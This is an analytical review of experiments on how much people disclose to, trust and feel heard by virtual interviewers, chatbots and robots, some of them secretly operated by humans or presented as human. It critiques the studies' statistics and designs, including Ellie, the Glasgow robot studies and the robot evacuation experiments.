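The averages rule out the possibility that F is the misprint and d is correct. They differ by 2.07, and their standard errors combine to √(0.69² + 0.63²), or about 0.93. Squaring the ratio of the difference to the combined error gives an F of about 4.9, as printed, whereas a d of 0.75 would need an F of about 18. Because the four cells were unequal in size, this calculation is off by a few hundredths.

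The difference in fear was d = 0.39, which means the average person in the human frame was more fearful than about 65 percent of people in the computer frame. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.73, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to fairly large. The evidence on impression management is slightly weaker. Gratch and colleagues report p = 0.05, but an F of 3.88 with 141 degrees of freedom gives 0.051, just above the usual threshold. That difference of 0.001 hardly matters, but both results are close enough to the threshold that modest chance variation could have made them clearly nonsignificant.

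### What the actual operator changed

Whether wizards or the program ran Ellie significantly affected only usability ratings, which were higher for the wizards, probably because the program made more mistakes. Fear and impression management hardly changed, as the theory predicts, since people can only be inhibited by an observer they believe in. The effect of what people were told about who was listening also didn't detectably depend on who actually ran Ellie.

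These null results are uncertain. For fear, the operator effect is about d = 0.14, with an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so it could be as large as the effect of the frame. It is also unclear whether participants were randomly assigned to the wizard-operated or automatic version. Gratch and colleagues describe random assignment to the frames. The university's press release, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), describes random assignment to the operators as well. But DeVault and colleagues present the two versions as successive stages of the project. If so, they may have drawn somewhat different people.

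DeVault and colleagues also compared the two versions using only sessions with the computer frame. People felt more rapport with Ellie when wizards ran her (d = 0.44) and thought her a better listener (d = 0.61), but they were no more willing to share information with her. Average agreement that they were willing to share was 4.03 out of 5 with the wizards and 4.07 with the program. If rapport makes people more open, the wizards' version should have scored higher, although more than 80 percent of people in both groups agreed, which left little room for a difference.

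Rapport may also have differed between the frames. Gratch and colleagues reason that using the same character throughout held it constant. That kept Ellie's behaviour the same, but a nod may feel warmer to someone who thinks a person chose it. If participants felt less heard by a supposed program, as in *AI can help people feel heard*, the computer frame reduced their fear even though they felt less rapport.

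### What people told Ellie

People can feel comfortable disclosing something without disclosing it. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only participants' own reports, but argue that the impression management scale is "covert" because it measures the tendency indirectly. This is a fair defence of the scale, but it doesn't show that people gave Ellie truer answers, because they filled in the scale after the interview.

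Scores on the scale may not change much with an audience either. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* compared several ways of interviewing people online and found nearly identical scores on a 16-item version of the same inventory. A video interviewer can see the respondent and a survey has no interviewer watching, so if being watched strongly affected scores, they should have differed between the two.

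Lucas and colleagues reported better evidence in a journal version of the study, published the same year in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which added two measures of behaviour. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an observer rated how willing participants were to disclose personal information in response to sensitive questions, such as "How close are you to your family?" Abrams reports that participants were also asked about something they felt guilty about or an event they would like to erase from memory. Those who were told they were talking to a computer disclosed more and showed more intense sadness in the video recordings.

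These are the most persuasive results in the study, because they concern what people did during the interview. But they come from the same 239 recruits, so they extend the original experiment rather than replicate it. The sadness result fits Aharoni and Fridlund's finding that students smiled more at a supposedly human interviewer. In both experiments, people seem to have tried to look happier when they believed they were dealing with a person. Neither behavioural measure shows whether the answers were accurate, since a person can talk openly and still leave out how much they drink.

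### The cost of being watched

The human frame told participants both that a human controlled Ellie and that this person could see and hear them. The results might therefore show only that people dislike being watched by a stranger, not that they find a machine reassuring.

Gratch and colleagues would accept much of this, since mere belief is by definition a belief about being observed. One participant in the human frame complained about the people "in the other room listening in" and "would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there". Another would have been more comfortable "if nobody was watching". People in the computer frame were more inclined to praise the machine, and one remarked that "a human being would be judgmental". But that person was comparing Ellie with an imagined interviewer. Participants also volunteered all these remarks, and the researchers chose which to print.

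The questionnaire scores add slight support to this reading. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services research* notes that impression management varies with whether people answer publicly or anonymously, while self-deception doesn't. Ellie's participants followed the same pattern, but their self-deception scores were also a little lower in the computer frame (d of about 0.19), and the study was too small to show that the frame affected the two scores differently.

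A hidden colleague is also a poor stand-in for a doctor. Participants couldn't see her reactions, and she was a stranger who could only reply with recorded lines. A patient can watch a doctor's face and ask why a question matters, and usually wants the doctor's help. These differences might make people fear the hidden observer more than a doctor, but they might also fear her less because they would never have to meet her.

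An additional group, told that a program controlled Ellie while a colleague only watched, could have separated the effect of control from that of observation. If its members were as fearful as people in the human frame, being watched would explain the result. If they were as relaxed as people in the computer frame, the explanation would be human control of the conversation.

The experiment also had no group that answered the same questions on an ordinary form, so it can't show that Ellie's rapport adds anything to anonymity. Lucas's team later made that comparison with service members and veterans. Gratch and colleagues cite a doctoral thesis by Vardoulakis as a reason for caution. In it, people's answers to a virtual human became more flattering over time, while their answers to a text-based system became less so. Ellie's participants met her only once, so the experiment can't show whether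 their answers would have changed in the same way.

Many descriptions of the study overstate what it tested. Abrams wrote that patients are more willing to disclose personal information to virtual humans than to "actual ones", and Fu (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, still describes it as a comparison of virtual humans with real ones. The experiment had no face-to-face human interviewer. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, more accurately say that people disclosed more personal details when told that the virtual human was autonomous than when told that a person in another room was operating it.

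Some participants were told that Ellie was automatic but met the wizards' version. They felt comfortable talking about their symptoms because they believed nobody was listening, but hidden operators were following every answer. Weisband and Kiesler had warned in 1996 that if people let down their guard with computers because of a false sense of privacy, anyone who wants sensitive information has an easy and cheap way to get it.

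## Later studies of disclosure and why they disagree

The 2014 experiment with Ellie had no group that answered the same questions on an ordinary form or talked to a person face to face. Researchers have since made both comparisons, and others have again varied only what participants are told about their partner. Depending on the study, people told a perceived machine more than they told a form, as much as they told a person, or clearly less. Much of the conflict arises because researchers compared different things and counted different things as disclosure.

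### Compared with a form

American soldiers fill in an official health questionnaire when they return from a deployment, and their answers go into their military records. Many are reluctant to report symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), partly because they fear losing a job placement or a security clearance. In 2017 Lucas and colleagues tested whether soldiers would report more to a virtual interviewer. A program ran the interviewer and participants knew it, so the study was not a Wizard-of-Oz experiment.

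In the first study, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, answered questions about three core symptoms: intrusive memories, avoidance, and being constantly on guard. Each soldier answered on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with the interviewer. They were told beforehand that nobody would observe the conversation. Two coders then decided whether each spoken answer counted as a "yes".

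Soldiers reported an average of 0.79 symptoms to the interviewer, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.25 on the official one. The sample was so small that these averages correspond to 19, 8 and 6 "yes" answers. Anonymity alone made almost no difference, which is odd if soldiers were hiding symptoms to protect their careers. An earlier and much larger study found two to four times as many mental health symptoms on anonymous forms.

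The interviewer's questions were also worded differently from the form's. The form had yes-or-no questions about the past month, while the interviewer asked to hear about "any bad dreams you've had". Lucas and colleagues therefore used the interviewer's wording on the form in a second study, with 126 service members and veterans. The gap shrank from 0.46 of a symptom to 0.16 (1.21 against 1.05) and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

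The gap was larger among people who scored below the median on a separate PTSD checklist. They reported 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form, while higher scorers reported about the same number either way. Lucas and colleagues suggest that an interviewer could find people whom questionnaires miss. They may be right, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Someone who carelessly ticks low answers on forms that day is more likely to fall in the low-scoring half, and will probably score higher on any measure that the carelessness doesn't affect.

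Lucas and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations for the overall gap. Everyone completed the anonymous form before the interview, so they had time to think about the questions. People also tend to answer an open spoken question with a story, which may include a symptom they wouldn't have ticked on a form. The two studies suggest that a sympathetic interviewer increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity, but they don't show by how much. They also can't show that the extra symptoms were real, because nobody compared the answers with a clinician's diagnosis.

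### Compared with a person in the room

Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, had each participant talk to three partners in random order in a soundproof room at the University of Glasgow. The partners were a small humanoid robot called NAO, a Google Nest Mini speaker and the experimenter. The experimenter also secretly ran both machines by pressing buttons outside the room. All three partners asked scripted questions about topics such as money, work, relationships and health, and the experimenter stayed silent while people answered him.

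People said more to the person in all three experiments, although the difference was not statistically significant in the first. The table gives the average number of words per answer. The values of d are calculated from the published averages and standard errors.

| Experiment | Robot | Voice assistant | Person | d, person against robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (26 people) | 96.5 | 90.2 | 131.7 | 0.27 |
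| Second (27 people) | 46.2 | 47.0 | 88.7 | 1.08 |
| Third (61 people) | 85.8 | 84.5 | 127.2 | 0.51 |

Some of this difference reflects how people speak to machines. In the third experiment, participants talked to the person for an average of 49 seconds and to the robot for 40. Dividing words by seconds gives roughly 155 words a minute to the person and 130 to the robot, so slower speech accounts for nearly half of the gap in words. Richards and Underwood reported in 1984 that people slow down for a supposed computer. A shorter transcript may therefore mean that the speaker disclosed less or was speaking carefully to be understood.

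The experiments also changed much more than the frame. Participants talked either to a man who sat opposite them and nodded or to a machine they believed worked by itself. The experimenters had told them that nobody would actively listen to the conversations with the machines unless something seemed to go wrong. A similar assurance may have made people more comfortable with Ellie, but in Glasgow it may have given participants less reason to elaborate, since they thought nobody was listening.

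Participants' own impressions didn't always match the word counts. In the second experiment, they rated how much they had disclosed at 4.12 out of 7 for the person, 3.87 for the robot and 2.97 for the speaker. They felt they had told the robot almost as much as the person, though they had used about half as many words with it. They felt they had told the robot more than the speaker, though they had said the same amount to both. The robot's face and gestures may have made the conversation feel more personal without making participants talk longer.

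Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, went back to the transcripts to see whether people had also talked about different things with each partner. They used software to sort the answers by meaning and found no significant differences in how often each theme came up. They concluded that people keep to much the same themes whether they are talking to a human or a machine.

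But the experimenters had chosen the themes. In the first experiment they asked about academic assessment, student finances and balancing university with the rest of life. The software found three groups of answers, which were about lecturers' feedback, finances and university-life balance. The experimenters had divided the questions among the partners at random, so each group was likely to contain a similar number of answers to each partner. The analysis can't show whether someone who is asked about their family would mention a divorce to the person and a new puppy to the robot.

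### When only the label changes

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had participants chat online about either their feelings over something that concerned them or their schedule for the day. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot, but a human answered everyone. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that they used a human because the chatbots of the time couldn't respond well enough to emotional disclosure.

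People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic, better understood and warmer towards their conversation partner afterwards than people who described their schedule. The benefit and the amount they disclosed were about the same whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

This is good evidence against a large effect of the label, but weaker evidence of no effect. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, 98 people took part. If half of them heard each label, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in fear of being judged by Ellie (d = 0.39). The result also applies to a chatbot that can converse as well as a human, and Ho cautioned that the more limited chatbots people were using might not help as much.

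Laban's group later got a different result when both conditions used a program. According to PsyPost, 22 adults chatted with two identical scripted chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam". The title of the resulting paper, *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, indicates that people disclosed more when they thought they were talking to a human.

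Ho's participants met one partner each, whereas everyone in the later experiment met both "Sam" and "D12", which may have drawn attention to the label. Ho's human could also respond to what somebody had just said, while the chatbots kept to their script. A label may matter less when the partner is visibly responsive, as with the virtual characters in von der Pütten's experiment. With only 98 and 22 participants, the results could also differ by chance.

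### An imagined consultation

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people recruited online to imagine a mental health consultation. The conversation began with a patient who felt disconnected from friends and family, and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants rated how willing they would be to disclose private information about their mental health, rather than answering the question.

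One group saw the conversation as a phone chat with "MindGuideBot", and another saw the same chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe". A third group saw no picture and imagined having the conversation with a doctor in person. The researchers also measured disinhibition, the feeling of being less constrained than usual, and asked people how strongly they agreed that they had chatted with a machine-based agent.

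| Average rating | Chatbot | Doctor by computer | Doctor face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose | 3.85 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Disinhibition | 4.44 | 4.52 | 4.76 |
| Agreement that the partner was a machine | 5.92 | 5.12 | 3.10 |

Disinhibition didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the study gives no evidence that people felt freer with a chatbot. Participants were significantly more willing to talk to a doctor face to face than to a chatbot or a doctor on a computer. Alsaad and colleagues summarise this as less willingness to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on a computer was not significant (p = 0.15).

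That comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the label, because both groups saw the same conversation in the same format. The p-value is corrected for three comparisons and would have been about 0.05 without the correction. A small preference for the doctor is therefore plausible, though the study doesn't establish one.

The manipulation check makes the comparison even harder to interpret. People in the doctor-by-computer group agreed, on average, that they had chatted with a machine-based agent, scoring 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many may have doubted that a doctor was typing. Others may have taken "machine-based" to mean that the conversation happened on a phone, as it did. If many did doubt the doctor, then both groups included many people who thought they were talking to a machine, and the study would have underestimated the effect of believing that a human was there.

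### Machines that give little back

A listener can encourage disclosure by paying attention or by revealing something in return. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested the effect of attention by placing a robot in the room during interviews. A human interviewer asked 44 people about subjects ranging from their hobbies to times when loved ones had mistreated them. For some participants, a hidden operator turned a NAO robot's head towards whoever was speaking. Others had a motionless NAO or a stuffed toy robot instead.

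People rated the attentive robot 3.75 out of 5 for seeming to listen, compared with 2.33 for the motionless robot and 2.25 for the toy. Yet a coder found no significant difference in how intimate their answers were. With 13 to 16 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 1.1 or more, so it may have missed moderate effects. The interviewer had also introduced every robot as an "instrument", and a human was listening in all three conditions, so the robot's attentiveness may have had little effect on what people disclosed.

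In *Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026), the machine was the only partner and showed almost no social behavior. "Joanna" was a scheduling assistant that spoke through a small speaker, while a researcher in another room chose her lines from a soundboard. She asked when and where each item in a person's day would happen, whether they needed a reminder, and how stressful they expected it to be. Apart from greetings, thanks and a question or two about how things were going, she made no conversation, offered no opinions and told people nothing about herself.

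Even so, 28 of the 33 participants disclosed something. Four researchers read the transcripts of 114 sessions and marked 256 exchanges as possible self-disclosure. Ferland and colleagues report an average of 9.14 per person, but the average is 7.8, or a little over two per session, if the five people who disclosed nothing are included. One person accounted for 37 of the exchanges, while half of those who disclosed something did so five times or fewer.

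To check that the disclosures didn't depend on suspecting a human, the researchers looked at 11 people who said they had never suspected one. They averaged 9.45 disclosures, significantly more than zero. This shows very little, because a count can't be negative and a single disclosure by one person puts the average above zero. A more useful test would have compared Joanna with the same assistant presented as a person, but the study had no such group.

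The study gives good reason to doubt that a machine must reveal something about itself before people will open up. It is less clear whether people would tell a machine more if it did reveal something. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes one chatbot whose disclosures encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and another whose deeply personal disclosures failed to create intimacy. In *User self-disclosure towards a sexual health chatbot* (2023), a hidden human ran a chatbot that discussed condom use with 120 people. Varying how much the chatbot disclosed about itself gave inconclusive results.

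### What the studies compared

The studies used different measures of disclosure, and only some of them isolated the effect of believing that a partner is a machine.

| Study | Who or what ran the machine | What changed | What stayed the same | Measure of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues, second study | Program | Form or interviewer | Wording, promise of confidentiality | Symptoms reported |
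| Laban and colleagues | Hidden human | Frame, body, voice, whether anyone seemed to be listening | Scripted questions | Words, seconds, self-rating |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | Hidden human | Frame, topic | Human partner | Amount disclosed, benefits afterwards |
| "Sam" and "D12" | Program | Frame | Script | Amount disclosed |
| Georgia Tech | Hidden human | Robot's attention and appearance | Human interviewer, questions | Rated intimacy |
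| Ferland and colleagues | Hidden human | Nothing | Machine frame, restricted replies | Number of disclosures |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Nobody, since the conversation was imagined | Frame, and screen or face to face | Written conversation | Stated willingness |

### Why the results disagree

People told that their partner is a machine may disclose more because they worry less about being judged, but they may also hold back because they expect less sympathy or help. The overall effect should depend on which of these matters most in the situation.

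Fear of judgement matters only when people have something they would rather hide. Ellie asked about guilt and low moods, and Weisband and Kiesler had found that computers increased disclosure more when the questions were sensitive. Many of the Glasgow questions were about work or hobbies. Few people are ashamed of these, so removing the human listener would have brought little relief. Alsaad's results fit this explanation less well. Hearing voices carries a heavy stigma, yet people who imagined a chatbot asking about it felt no less constrained.

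People may also stay quiet for the listener's sake. In *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, older adults talked about their worries to a human or a robot over six weeks. Many had rarely or never told anyone else about these worries, often because they didn't want to be a burden. One participant who talked to the robot said that "with a human listener, I cannot say things that might burden them". Participants were more likely to report feeling at ease if they talked to the robot. A questionnaire about fear of being judged would not measure this concern for the listener.

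Privacy is a separate worry, about where the information goes afterwards. A soldier might not care what an interviewer thinks but still fear what the army will do with the answer. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a study by Sundar and colleagues in which people confided more readily in a chatbot than in a person, because they expected a machine to keep their information safer. Alsaad and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that privacy concerns made people less willing to talk to a chatbot, but they didn't measure those concerns.

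Both could be right, since people may trust a machine not to gossip without trusting the company that owns it. Laban and colleagues told participants that the speaker had no connection to Google and that its Wi-Fi was off. Participants were therefore unlikely to have given shorter answers because they worried about how a company would use the recordings, but the experiments also can't show how people would talk to the same speaker at home.

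The expected benefit of confiding in a human rather than a machine is probably greatest in medicine. Patients tell doctors embarrassing things because they want treatment, and someone who doubts that a chatbot can diagnose or treat them has less reason to confide in it. Participants who talked to Ellie were not choosing between her and a doctor who could help them. In Glasgow, the possible reward was being understood, and participants rated both machines far below the person in their ability to sense and feel. No study here measured how useful people expected disclosure to be, so this explanation is plausible but has not been tested directly.

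Asking people what they would disclose also differs from watching what they do. Someone imagining a consultation relies on their general opinion of chatbots, whereas someone in a conversation has a question to answer and may find silence awkward. Ferland's participants might well have said beforehand that they didn't want to confide in a calendar. Stated willingness may still predict whether a patient chooses to use a chatbot, which a laboratory study can't show because the experimenter makes that choice for participants.

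Finally, how much people disclose to a machine doesn't always match how much they benefit. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* notes that people shared more with a human than with a robot in Laban's earlier work, while another study found that people were less tense with a robot. It also describes an experiment in which people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks. They disclosed more over time and reported feeling less lonely, so comparisons based on a single meeting may underestimate how much people will eventually tell a machine.

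The benefit can also depend on when researchers measure it. In a later experiment for her doctoral thesis, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, Ho (2018) varied both whether the partner responded in a validating or an invalidating way and whether participants thought it was a chatbot or a human. Their immediate reactions depended only on the kind of response, but what they disclosed and how they felt later also depended on which partner they thought they had.

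## What changes when a machine is presented as a human

Researchers can also reverse the deception by having a program write the replies and telling participants, or letting them assume, that a person is writing them. In 2003 Shechtman and Horowitz could do this with a simple program because their students only had to discuss a ranking. With large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent writing, researchers can now do it in a conversation about someone's most treasured memory.

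Presenting a machine as a human can test whether the machine's own replies would work as well as a human's if people gave them the same credit. The hidden-human design can't test this because a human writes the replies, so it shows only how people treat a human's replies when they think a machine wrote them. Early programs were too clumsy for a fair test, since nobody would have taken them for a person for long. A language model can also write its replies in advance, so that every participant reads the same text whatever the label, and no wizard can behave differently with those who were told "machine".

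In the earlier notation, the everyday comparison between an openly artificial partner and an openly human one splits into two steps:

Y(machine, program) − Y(human, human) = [Y(human, program) − Y(human, human)] + [Y(machine, program) − Y(human, program)]

This section covers how people respond to a program's words when everyone thinks a human wrote them, and how that response changes when people learn, or are told, that a machine did.

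### Closeness after deep talk

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) measured both steps with 492 students in Germany. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Participants typed an answer, then read their partner's answer to the same question. Some got eight small-talk questions, and others got eight "deep-talk" questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

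The partner's answers were prepared in advance. Six came from students who had answered the questions in a laboratory, and six from fictional students created by Google's PaLM 2, a model long out of date, from a one-sentence prompt. Random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds made the partner seem live. Neither the human nor the artificial partners reacted to what participants said.

Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to largely overlapping. In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the humans (3.85), a difference of d = 0.36. After small talk, they felt closer to the humans (4.33) than to the AI (3.82), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

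The second study added 170 people who had deep talk with a partner labelled as an AI, and compared them with the deep-talk groups from the first study. People still warmed to the partner labelled as an AI, but closeness averaged 3.72 with that label and 4.17 with the human label (d = 0.24, p = 0.03).

Participants had also rated their closeness before the deep questions began, and those earlier ratings weaken the main result. The earlier ratings in the table are the final averages minus the published rises. The final averages for the two AI-labelled groups were calculated from the published totals.

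| Who wrote the answers | Label | Closeness before | Closeness after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| Humans | Human | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| AI | AI | about 2.7 | about 3.7 | 1.02 |
| Humans | AI | about 2.7 | about 3.7 | 1.03 |

The two human-labelled groups had the same experience before their first rating, hearing the same label and reading the same kind of AI-written introduction. The gap of 0.37 in their first ratings must therefore be chance, and it makes up more than half of the final gap of 0.63. The gap grew by only 0.26 as both groups' ratings rose, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6.

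Kleinert and colleagues had planned to use only the final ratings, because a first impression already reflects the partner's name, age and studies. That makes sense when the labels differ, since the label may also affect the first impression, but it is a poor reason to ignore first ratings when two groups have the same label and introductions. When they compared the rises from first to final ratings, pooling small talk and deep talk, the difference between humans and AI was practically negligible. The experiment gives good evidence that an AI's answers can bring strangers about as close as a human's, but much weaker evidence that they do better.

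The result for the label also depends on the same group. Among people who read human-written answers, the label made little difference (3.85 against about 3.7). The interaction was not significant, so the study can't establish that the label hurts AI-written answers more. But the claim that "AI wins when labelled human" relies heavily on about 84 people who happened to feel unusually close to their partner before the deep talk started.

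Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did well because it disclosed more. They measured disclosure with software that adds up the shares of words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI's answers scored 38.0, compared with 32.3 for the humans', and participants felt closer to partners who scored higher. But with six partners of each kind, any other difference between the AI's answers and the students' could produce the same correlation. The students also had reason to disclose less, because they believed someone in the same room would soon read their answers. The AI was answering as an invented student and had no privacy to protect.

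### Feeling heard

Yin, Jia and Wakslak had separated the two steps two years earlier, in *AI can help people feel heard*. Their participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply written by an AI or an untrained person. The replies were labelled as coming from an AI or a person, and some of the labels were false.

According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the boost from the AI's words and the penalty for its label were similar in size and roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* likewise reports that people felt equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate. Scores in the closeness study were also similar, at about 3.7 for an honestly labelled AI and 3.85 for an honestly labelled human.

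The AI seems to have gained its advantage partly by offering emotional support and limiting its practical suggestions. People often give too many suggestions when someone complains to them. The human writers had no training, so we can't infer from this result how the AI would compare with a good counsellor.

Later experiments mostly support the finding that people rate replies lower when they are labelled as AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. People found the replies labelled "human" more empathetic, but found them less empathetic the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports a similar drop among 84 graduate students in clinical psychology.

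In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated "human" advice as more empathetic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than "AI" advice, but no easier to understand. The joint label did just as badly as the AI one, so people were apparently reacting to the machine's involvement rather than to the lack of a human.

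Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), however, concluded in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* that people's reactions depended on how good and human-like the answers seemed. A catalogue entry, *10 questions to fall in love with ChatGPT*, describes 307 participants judging ten AI-written answers in a matchmaking scenario. The paper's conclusion needn't contradict the other results, because a label can lower people's opinion of an answer's quality. But it suggests that a label matters less when the answer itself gives people plenty to judge, as von der Pütten's team found with virtual characters.

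Ho, Hancock and Miner found no such penalty in 2018, but their study had less than a 25% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on closeness (d = 0.24). Besides the label, their participants also had about 25 minutes of conversation to judge by, while Yin's had a single message.

### Trust when both partners seem human

Kleinert and colleagues also tried to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

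*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance fraud, compared 22 people's trust in two partners. Both were introduced as human, but one was a language model. The model scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007) and emotional trust (p = 0.004). It also scored higher on reliableness, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08), although a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

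Both partners were presented as human, so the comparison measures only the effect of the program's words. It doesn't show how much trust would have remained if people had known they were talking to a program. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. Still, the result fits the closeness study in showing that people can come to feel warmly towards a program they take for a person, and that the program's writing need not prevent this.

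### A label that hardly anyone believed

Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people disclosed more to "Sam", who was presented as human, than to "Chatbot D12", even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots. It is therefore unclear how much such labels change what people believe about their partner.

Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concluded that the introduction changed people's behaviour even if they didn't believe it. That would fit Nass's idea that people respond to social cues mindlessly. It would also be a problem for the experiment with Ellie, which excluded everyone who failed the manipulation check on the assumption that the effect depended on belief.

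The difference could have more ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks Sam is probably a chatbot may still allow a one-in-five chance that he isn't, and write a little more just in case. Participants met both partners, so they could also have guessed that the researchers expected them to treat Sam differently. The name may have mattered too, since "Sam" is friendlier than "Chatbot D12". Adding a third chatbot with a human name and an honest description would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the claim to be human.

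Laban told Dolan that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude". People found Sam more comforting and thought he had more capacity to feel and act, but they rated D12 slightly friendlier and expressed stronger positive and negative emotions to it. They trusted the two about equally.

### Less fear and less comfort

People who thought a program was running Ellie were less afraid of being judged, and people who thought a program had written a sympathetic message got less from it. Both reactions make sense if people take the machine label to mean that nobody is there to judge them or care about them. Because the first reaction affects what people say and the second affects how they receive a reply, a patient could admit to heavy drinking more easily because the listener is a program, and then find its sympathy hollow.

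None of these experiments measured both fear and feeling heard in the same people. The comparison of Ellie's two frames measured fear and impression management but not whether people felt heard, and Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness but not fear. The study of Sam and D12 comes closest. People wrote less to the supposed machine and felt less comforted by it, but they expressed more emotion. Ellie's participants similarly showed more sadness when they thought no human was involved. The Sam and D12 study had 22 participants and did not measure fear, so it shows only that people could plausibly feel both less afraid and less heard with a machine.

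In the closeness study, the AI label shortened people's answers by about 8 percent, from 198 words to 182, but left the share of personal, emotional and social words unchanged. Kleinert and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. As in Glasgow, the questions touched on little that people would want to hide, so there was little fear for the label to reduce.

On this evidence, a machine label is most likely to help when people's answers matter more than the reply they get, as in screening for depression. It is most likely to hurt when they want comfort or have to decide whether to rely on advice. Labelling a program's words as human would avoid that harm, but it would deceive people and break any rule requiring an AI to identify itself.

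An accurate label can also put people off an AI before they read its reply. Wenger and colleagues had participants repeatedly choose whether a human or an AI, both truthfully labelled, would respond to an upsetting situation they had imagined. In the first study, people picked the human 57 percent of the time, although they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. A second study gave nearly the same result.

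The human replies in those studies came from undergraduate research assistants. When the researchers replaced them with replies selected for quality, some of them from trained crisis responders, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points and people chose the human 62 percent of the time. The size of the AI's advantage therefore depends a good deal on who writes the human replies. Not everyone preferred a human, either. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose the AI more often than not.

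## Experiments on following and obeying robots run by hidden operators

The studies described so far measured what people told a perceived machine and how its replies made them feel. Others tested what people do when a robot gives directions, makes a request or disagrees with them. In some of these experiments everyone complied, and the researchers called this over-trust. Whether it was over-trust depends on what the participants knew when they complied.

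### When following a machine is a mistake

Relying on a machine is excessive only if the person has reason to think it less reliable than the alternative. Suppose someone must choose between a robot's route out of a building and the way they came in. Following the robot is over-trust if, judging by everything the person has seen, its route is less likely to be safe than the other.

In an invented example, a visitor starts out thinking that r is 0.95 and a is 0.9. When the robot gets lost on the way to a meeting room, r drops to 0.7. If an alarm sounds and the visitor still follows the robot, that is over-trust. But if the visitor also sees smoke in the hallway they came by, a might drop to 0.5, and following the robot becomes sensible again. To show over-trust, a researcher therefore needs to know what people thought of both routes.

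When a robot makes a request, the test is whether the person had reason to think that agreeing would do more harm than refusing.

### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and asked each to follow a brightly coloured robot that a hidden researcher was driving. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side.

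The robot led the volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. On some trips the driver first steered the robot into the wrong room and around in two circles. On others the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

While the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red lights, and its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

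All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform poorly minutes earlier. If a fraction p of all such people would follow, the chance that all 26 do is p²⁶. This falls to 2.5 percent when p is about 0.87, so the exact 95 percent confidence interval is 87 to 100 percent. For the 13 who had seen the robot err, the same calculation gives 75 to 100 percent, so the earlier mistakes could deter up to a quarter of people even though none of these 13 refused.

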